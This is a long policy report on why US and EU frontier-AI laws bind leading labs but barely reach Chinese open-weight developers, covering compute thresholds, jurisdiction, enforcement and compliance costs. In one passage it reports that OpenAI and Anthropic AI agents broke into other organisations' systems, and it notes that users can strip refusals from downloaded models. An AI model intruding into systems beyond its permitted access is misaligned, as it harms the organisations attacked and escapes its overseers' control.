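# Foreign AI developers that catch up, and the limits of rules on domestic frontier labs

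## What first-instance rules are and who the followers are

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that build or defend critical software, under *Project Glasswing* (2026). In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and then put it online for anyone to download. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete, working attacks without human help.

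In this report, a leader is a developer that is among the first to reach a capability, and a follower is one that reaches it later, from outside the jurisdiction that regulates the leaders. A first-instance rule is an obligation that applies to the first models to reach a capability, usually because their training used more than a set amount of computation or because their developer exceeds a set size. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview. A law requiring American companies to do so would have faced the same difficulty, because it would have bound Anthropic and left Z.ai free to publish.

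### Frontier models and training compute

Policy writers use "frontier model" in two senses. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) uses it for the most capable models available at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Some of its authors preferred a definition closer to Luong's. A Chinese model that equals the best American model of five months ago is behind the frontier by Luong's definition, but by the 2023 definition it is as much a frontier model as the one it matched.

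Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will be dangerous, so legislators need something they can measure in advance. They have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). For Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with one trillion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, that gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Luong's paper estimates 1.5 × 10²⁵, about fourteen times lower. The difference probably comes from the model's design. Many large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only that fraction counts in the calculation.

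A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties apply. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have cost roughly $100 million or more at 2023 prices. California later wrote the same number into law, and the European Union set its threshold at a tenth of that. A compute threshold is simple and objective. A developer knows before training starts whether it will cross the threshold, and one that can afford the training can probably afford the compliance. However, algorithms improve, so the same number of operations yields more capability every year, and increasingly able models fit under a fixed threshold. Anderljung and colleagues raised this drawback and suggested that a formula could lower the threshold as scores on standard tests rise.

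### What open weights change

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor how they use it, refuse requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the "weights"), run them and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, that users can adapt an open model to their own purposes while keeping their data private, which matters more to many of them than a small advantage in performance.

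Releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Monitoring and bans depend on a hosted service, which a downloaded model doesn't have. A downloaded model does keep its trained refusals. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, noted in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its refusals, however well it resists trick prompts.

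A model's size somewhat limits who those people are. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, far too many for an ordinary computer. Most users of such a model depend on a hosting company, which may not be the developer, to run it on its own or rented servers. Controls could therefore be placed on hosts, but they wouldn't stop an attacker with enough money to rent the hardware directly.

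### First instance and spread

A dangerous capability poses different risks when it first appears than when many people have it. At the first instance, the developer may not know what it has made, thieves may take the weights before release, or the model may reach the public before anyone has prepared for it. These risks all arise in or around a single company, so a rule can require that company to test the model, report the results, guard the weights, and hold back the release.

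Later the capability spreads, which Anderljung and colleagues called the proliferation problem. When they wrote, training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars and running one cost vastly less, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. A capability can spread through publication, theft or reproduction. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, the weights were on public websites within about a week. Then, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, Stanford researchers trained LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation.

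The debate uses two measures of time. The lag is the time between a leader's model and the first follower model that performs as well on a stated test. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, implies a lag of about four months for one set of hacking tasks. Lead time runs from a capability's first appearance to its wide availability, and is seen as time to prepare. Delaying the release of a model's weights can lengthen the lead time without changing the lag. For example, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

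A compute threshold suits the first instance fairly well, because new capabilities have tended to come out of the largest training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025. Its successor, Grok 4, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Luong, more than thirty times the figure for Qwen3-Max. Followers can reach the same capability with much less compute because they start later, with better algorithms and the knowledge that it is possible, and sometimes with a leader's outputs to learn from. They also have to use compute efficiently because they have much less of it. Epoch AI found that in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

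GLM-5.3 shows how a dangerous capability can arrive without a large new training run. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) says that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a trained model on particular kinds of task. Its hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected. On ExploitGym, a test of 869 exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

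GLM-5.2 may have been trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses 40 billion of its parameters on each token, so by the rule of thumb its main training run would have needed more than 400 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, over eleven times what Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. This is a rough estimate, because Z.ai has not disclosed its training data and post-training adds more operations, but only a very unusual training run would close a gap of that size.

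After a model is published, the threshold covers even less, because people who download or host the model need not train anything. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw one gap, in which a developer publishes a model just under the threshold and someone else trains it past that point. They proposed light duties on publishing any model within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold.

Extrapolating from past growth, Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If followers share in that growth, their models would also cross a fixed compute threshold, and the rules would then apply to followers abroad only if the law extends to foreign companies.

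### The main followers and why they publish

Four Chinese developers come up most often:

- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, as TechBriefly (2026) reported.
- Moonshot AI is a startup with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and the weights eleven days later; UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint test by the two governments' institutes.
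- DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its R1 model of January 2025 showed how close a Chinese company could get with modest means, and set off the largest one-day loss in value that any American company had suffered.
- Alibaba, the large technology company, makes the Qwen models and is China's leading cloud provider. Other developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen.

Limited compute is one reason these companies give their weights away. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five per cent of America's computing power, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested under $40 billion, though another estimate puts Chinese spending as high as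 $98 billion. A company that publishes its weights can let users abroad run the model on their own hardware, and developers everywhere improve the model at no cost to the company.

Trust is another reason. In an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning that they won't send their data to a Chinese company's servers. They may accept the same model if they can run it on their own servers. Li also said that Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but that the fame DeepSeek won with R1 changed the minds of Z.ai's leaders.

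Published weights also help China's chip industry, because domestic chipmakers can tune their hardware and software to a model they can inspect. *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, from the newsletter Recode China AI, describes how Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Baidu.

The state's role is less clear. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as a calculated national strategy that helps Beijing hedge against American chip controls and win influence in developing countries. Meinhardt and colleagues trace official support for open source back to at least 2017, but find that the state has mostly provided a favourable environment, with little direct subsidy. They also find that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no state help. Z.ai's change of course fits the second account better, since the company saw a rival become famous and copied it. Official encouragement may do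 more to explain why the practice has lasted than why Z.ai adopted it.

The practice is not universal, either. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing it. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted full publication and managers who wanted revenue from paid access. Baidu moved toward openness and published some of its flagship models in 2025. These are business decisions that companies can reverse for future models, but not for weights already online.

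### Limits that the 2023 paper named, and five responses

*Frontier AI Regulation* argued for rules on leading developers and acknowledged where those rules might fail. It warned that dangerous capabilities could quickly reach criminals and hostile governments, whom no regulator can bind, and it expected others to reproduce most new results within one or two years. None of its five examples of spread involved a Chinese developer. It also warned of "regulatory flight", in which companies move to countries with lighter rules. To counter this, it proposed regulating the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer is based, because users will not move abroad for access to a model and companies want their business. This approach gives a government some hold over a company that sells access, but much less over model weights that a developer has already released publicly.

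The paper counts a model's capabilities as dangerous only if access to them significantly raises the risk above what it would be without that access. This test is sensible when applied to one model at a time. But it also means that each follower's release weakens the case for restricting the leader whose model it has matched, a further difficulty that the paper does not spell out.

There are five views on what to do. Critics of first-instance rules see mostly drawbacks in them, because a comparable foreign model arrives anyway and the rules themselves may drive users to it, an effect known as displacement. Defenders say the delay is worthwhile because a few months are enough to fix at least some of the systems that a new capability could be used to attack. A third group would restrict foreign models at home, by barring their use or by placing duties on the companies that host them. A fourth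 would slow the followers down by denying them advanced chips, the outputs of leading models and stolen weights. A fifth believes that only rules shared between countries, including China, can cover a capability that companies in several countries reach within months of one another.

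## Which foreign developers the frontier laws reach

A frontier law can change what a foreign developer does only if it covers companies based abroad, the developer passes its thresholds, and the regulator can make the developer comply. The California, New York and EU laws are all worded broadly enough to cover a Chinese company. But based on published figures, neither Z.ai nor Alibaba seems to reach the compute threshold in the two state laws. The EU's lower threshold probably catches Alibaba and may catch Z.ai, but European regulators have few ways to make a company comply if it only publishes model weights.

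### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or begun to. A "large frontier developer" also has annual revenue above $500 million. The operation count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

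SB 53 requires all frontier developers, large or not, to publish a transparency report on a new model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The report covers matters such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. All frontier developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and disclose the results of their risk assessments. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large developers. The law does not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model, or to hold back one that turns out to be dangerous.

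These definitions are not limited to companies in California or the United States. The statute also counts a model as deployed once its developer makes it available to others for use, modification or copying, which fairly describes publishing weights. A Chinese company that trained a model past 10²⁶ operations and put it online would therefore fall within the wording. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the duties fall on whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a model, so an American company that only hosted the Chinese model would not be covered.

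An earlier draft would have come closer to covering the foreign developers that are catching up. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust parts of the law by regulation. The state's Department of Technology now sends the legislature yearly recommendations on whether to update the definitions, but any change requires a new law.

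New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments align the Act with California's law and give rulemaking and enforcement to the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers of frontier models will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents from 1 January 2027, with the heaviest duties again falling on large developers.

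The amendments also removed a New York provision aimed at developers that follow the frontier labs. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The amended Act uses California's compute test instead.

New York's law is more explicit than California's about territory. The Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A Chinese model that a Manhattan bank runs on its own servers is arguably operating in New York, even if its developer has never dealt with anyone in the state. The duties would still fall on the developer, and only if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

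### The White House accord and a Senate bill

The federal government has no comparable law. It has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it describes:

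- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

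The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord covers only the six companies that signed it, all of them American, so compute thresholds and territorial scope don't matter. It is the clearest example of a commitment that applies to leading developers but not to those catching up, though it burdens the leaders less than a statute would because they can stop complying without a penalty.

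Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a more demanding proposal in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce and impose civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the penalty for a single violation would reach California's maximum in four days.

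The bill's effect on followers would depend on how it defines the developers it covers. A definition based on supplying a model to Americans would cover a company like Z.ai, but one based on a company's size or where it trains its models could leave Z.ai out. The definition may well change before anything becomes law. If Congress does not pass the bill before newly elected members take their seats in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

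### The EU's market test

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties on any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and supplies it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The Act's preamble gives downloads and APIs as examples.

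A Chinese company that, as part of its business, publishes weights for anyone to download, including Europeans, has therefore placed its model on the EU market. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it remains the provider even if somebody else runs the download site. Chinese companies have had notice of the Act's reach. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai that the rules extend to providers outside the EU that supply AI systems to the European market.

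A developer can try to stay outside the law's reach by clearly excluding the EU from where its model may be distributed and used. In that case, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe as the model's provider. This gives regulators a company nearby to deal with, but it puts a developer's duties on a company that did not train the model and may know little about how it was made.

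All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the provider breaks its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office therefore has a contact in the EU, but the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, so appointing a representative doesn't give the EU access to any of the developer's money.

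Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test the models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce EU-wide risks from them, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

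Open-source developers get a partial exemption. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They then do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities and downstream companies, and foreign developers do not have to appoint a representative. They must still produce a copyright policy and a summary of training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the obligations of a company like Z.ai depend largely on whether its model has passed 10²⁵ operations.

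Providers can show they comply by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and says it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them.

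### Z.ai and Alibaba measured against the thresholds

GLM-5, the first model in Z.ai's current series, uses 40 billion parameters per token. When Z.ai launched it in February 2026, the company gave the amount of training data as 28.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the estimate is

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about two thirds of the EU threshold and about a fifteenth of the American one. The following table compares it with Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's closed model, using Luong's estimate of its compute.

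| | Z.ai, GLM-5 | Alibaba, Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated training compute | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk (10²⁵) | Just below | Above |
| Frontier model in California and New York (10²⁶) | Below, by a factor of 15 | Below, by a factor of 7 |
| Annual revenue | $105 million | About $137 billion |
| Large developer's revenue test ($500 million) | Below | Far above |

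The American result for Z.ai is fairly safe, since the estimate is unlikely to be too low by a factor of fifteen. The European result is much less certain. Z.ai has disclosed how much data it used to train GLM-5, but not GLM-5.2, which may have been trained on more. A model with the same number of active parameters would reach the 10²⁵ threshold with about 42 trillion tokens. The estimate also leaves out post-training, whereas the AI Act counts fine-tuning and even the computation used to generate synthetic training data. If all this additional computation came to about half that of the original GLM-5 run, the model would cross the threshold. Z.ai would then need a representative in Europe and would have to meet all the systemic-risk duties. Only Z.ai has the figures needed to settle this, and the Act relies on the provider to report them.

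The Commission can still designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account its results on standard tests, its size and its number of users. But the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, a requirement that is hard to apply to developers that are still catching up. Despite its hacking ability, GLM-5.3 was not among the most advanced models overall at its release, and Z.ai could contest a designation on that ground.

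CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of California's threshold but slightly above the $100 million in the earlier draft. CAISI also reports that the company's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, Z.ai would take in about $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. It would then pass SB 53's revenue test in 2029, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Slightly faster growth would bring that forward by a year. The revenue test matters only for a company that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

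Alibaba reported revenue of about $137 billion for the year to March 2025, more than 270 times the revenue threshold. But a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, and Alibaba isn't one if Qwen3-Max is its largest training run. Alibaba has not said how many parameters Qwen3-Max uses on each token. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the model would have to use around 460 billion of its trillion parameters, an implausibly large share for a mixture-of-experts model. It would need only about 46 billion to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so Luong's finding that it is above that threshold is plausible but not certain. The open-source exemption wouldn't cover this model, because Alibaba has not published the weights.

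*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, defining an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Alibaba's revenue would therefore be added to Moonshot's only if Alibaba's stake in Moonshot amounted to control. DeepSeek's position may be different, because the revenue of the hedge fund High-Flyer counts towards DeepSeek's if Liang Wenfeng controls both companies.

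### Enforcing a duty from a distance

California's Attorney General can sue a developer for violating SB 53, but the court needs jurisdiction over the developer, which generally requires that the company has directed some of its business at the state. Selling API access to Californian customers would probably be enough. Uploading a file that anyone can download is a weaker connection. If the state won, it would still need assets in the United States to collect from, because foreign courts seldom enforce another country's penalties. That is a small obstacle in the case of Alibaba, whose cloud business has data centres in the United States. A developer with no American staff, accounts or servers could ignore the judgment for as long as it was willing to forgo business in the country.

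The Commission's powers are much stronger. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, and order a provider to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of these powers, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for a false or incomplete answer to a request for information. The fixed amount is a heavy penalty for a small company, since €15 million is about a sixth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. For Alibaba, 3 per cent would be roughly $4 billion.

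The effect of these powers depends on how the developer supplies its model. The Commission can test an open-weight model without anyone's cooperation by downloading it. It can also restrict a paid service, and a developer that wants European business customers has a reason to comply before that happens. A recall order is much less effective against published weights, because it could at most remove the files from websites in Europe.

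An Italian case under a different law shows how a dispute might go. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled users' personal data. The authority said the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights.

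Staffing also limits enforcement. The unit that uses the new powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size has to choose its cases, and companies that answer its letters are easier to supervise.

### Signatures and enforcement so far

The Commission's first list of signatories to the code of practice, in August 2025, contained no major Chinese developer. By January 2026 Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek still had not signed, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed, but Meta had also declined, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have filed under SB 53, and on the estimates above neither Z.ai nor Alibaba would have had to file for these models.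 New York's duties don't begin until January 2027.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier obligations. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative and either signed the code or met its requirements in another way. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for such providers, so it has first-hand knowledge of the requests and a commercial interest in the duty to appoint one.

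It isn't known whether any Chinese company was among the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, declined to name them to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, including how they prevent the theft of their models. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Commission chose companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not replied to its informal enquiries. Chinese developers could fit that description, but so could many small European ones.

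The only publicly named recipients of the AI Office's requests are American. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The companies were already cooperating with European authorities in other ways, and by 10 September they had given the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it was testing.

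## The case that rules on leaders add cost without cutting availability

Frontier laws bind American companies far more firmly than Chinese ones. Critics argue that these laws therefore raise the leaders' costs and do little to limit what an attacker can get. The argument has four steps:

1. The harm an attacker can do with AI depends on the best model the attacker can get.
2. Soon after a leader reaches a dangerous capability, a follower publishes a model that has it too.
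3. The leader's rules do not bind the follower.
4. A rule that makes the leader withhold its model therefore changes who supplies the capability, and hardly changes whether attackers have it.

Critics add that under such rules, leading labs lose revenue and do research more slowly, users move to models with weaker safeguards, and the United States loses influence over standards abroad. If all of this is right, a rule could leave the public less safe than it would be without one.

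### From SB 1047 to Kimi K3

The argument developed around SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to hire auditors, include a way to shut the model down, and give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB-1047, that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and that this was "the worst time" for unproven burdens. It called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil". But foreign competition took up little of its 14-page letter, which mostly concerned startups, vague wording and constitutional law. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* came closer to the availability argument, though its concern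 was the falling cost of computation rather than China. It argued that the first company over the threshold would be regulated permanently, while a competitor "could train a model six months later" and escape regulation.

Some Democrats also objected to the bill. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that it could damage California's innovation economy "without any clear benefit for the public". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

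China became more prominent in the debate over federal pre-emption, the proposal that national law should override state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to neutralise any benefit China might get from burdensome state laws on American companies. That August, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) told Governor Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from inconsistent rules that slowed their American competitors.

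David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, is the most prominent holder of this view. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he worried that 1,200 different state AI laws could cause America to lose the AI race. In June he opposed an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". He did not deny the danger, and described Anthropic's Mythos as being at the level of a cyber weapon.

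When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) presents his post as a response to Anthropic's proposal, five weeks earlier, that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument against a moratorium on AI development, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

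Sacks and Johnson are mainly concerned with whether the United States or China wins the AI race. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, focuses more narrowly on availability. She says in TaiwanPlus' *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race* that restricting access to advanced models will not stop bad actors, especially as China's open models improve. The United States could stay well ahead of China and still face attackers using an older Chinese model.

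### How well the steps hold

The claim that harm depends on the best available model is most convincing for hacking, where a model can do much of the work itself. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, Rinehart (2025) argues in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that the real danger is access to the materials. Attackers also need a model that will do what they ask, so a weaker open-weight model whose refusals they can remove may serve them better than a stronger closed one whose developer monitors its use. This supports the critics' case, because good safeguards on a leader's model protect the public from its capabilities only until somebody publishes an equivalent model without them.

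How soon a follower supplies a capability depends on the capability. Kimi K3 beat the best American models in blind tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. That result is little evidence of its ability to help with a biological weapon. For hacking, the British AI Security Institute's figure of about four months is more relevant, and it supports the critics.

The lag might also persist if the leaders slowed down. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises an unnamed analysis, which holds that China's progress depends on America's, so stronger American rules would slow both. That is plausible for a rule that slowed research, but less so for one that only held back releases. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, for example, and Z.ai still announced GLM-5.3 about four months later. This isn't a clean test, because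 other strong American models were on sale in the meantime, but competitors could learn from Anthropic's announcement alone that such a capability was within reach.

This step of the argument could fail if Beijing denied foreigners China's most advanced models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees early signs that Chinese officials are debating whether to do so, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026).

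Critics are largely right that the rules do not bind followers today, but legislators could change part of this by lowering the thresholds or covering any sufficiently capable model, wherever its developer is based. Elly Rostoum writes in an essay for the think tank CEPA that Anthropic favours mandatory testing on those terms. The critics' stronger argument is that changing the definitions would not bring back weights that have already been published.

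Once followers have published a capability, forcing the leader to keep its own version closed stops very few attackers and may keep a useful tool from defenders. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, one security researcher said he uses frontier models to see which threats are coming, and worried that restrictions would leave defenders less able to do so. Before a follower has published, the argument shows only that a restriction will be temporary.

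### What the rules cost

A cheap rule can be worth having even if its benefits are small. The published cost estimates cover duties to test, document and report.

| Rule | Estimated cost per developer or model | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Draft EU duties of 2023, model at 10²⁶ operations | About €1.4 million, or 0.07% of investment in the model | The Future Society |
| Draft EU duties of 2023, model at 10²⁴ operations | About €0.8 million, or 1.34% of investment | The Future Society |
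| Proposed federal reporting rule | 333 hours a year, if 15 companies share the total | Commerce Department |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 draft | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Language models, at Rinehart's request |

None of these figures is solid. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) comes from a think tank that wanted stricter rules, though it based its estimates on the most demanding draft then under negotiation and on San Francisco salaries. For the smaller model, it budgeted for five extra staff over three months and an outside evaluation. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) cites the federal figure and reports that industry groups thought it much too low. Rinehart, a critic of the RAISE Act, asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours compliance would take.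 He took the wide spread in their estimates as a sign that the cost would be hard to predict.

Even the high estimates of compliance costs are small for a frontier company. At $400 an hour, 2,810 hours cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. Some of the work is also not new. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, developers meet SB 53's transparency-report requirement if they already publish the required information in the documents accompanying their models. OpenAI told Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs and asked him to protect smaller ones.

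The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger. Fifty state laws at $1.1 million each would cost a company about $55 million in the first year, or 11 per cent of that revenue, if none of them overlapped. Real state laws would overlap a good deal. In any case, the cost of a patchwork is a reason to have one national rule, which is what OpenAI said it wanted.

Withholding a model costs far more, and the cost is harder to estimate. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which the government can review a new model for up to 30 days before launch. If Sacks is right about the American lead, 30 days is between a ninth and a sixth of it. The company can continue its research during the review, so its technical lead need not shrink by that much. But it loses sales during the short period when nobody else offers anything as good, and an open-ended ban could last for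 that whole period.

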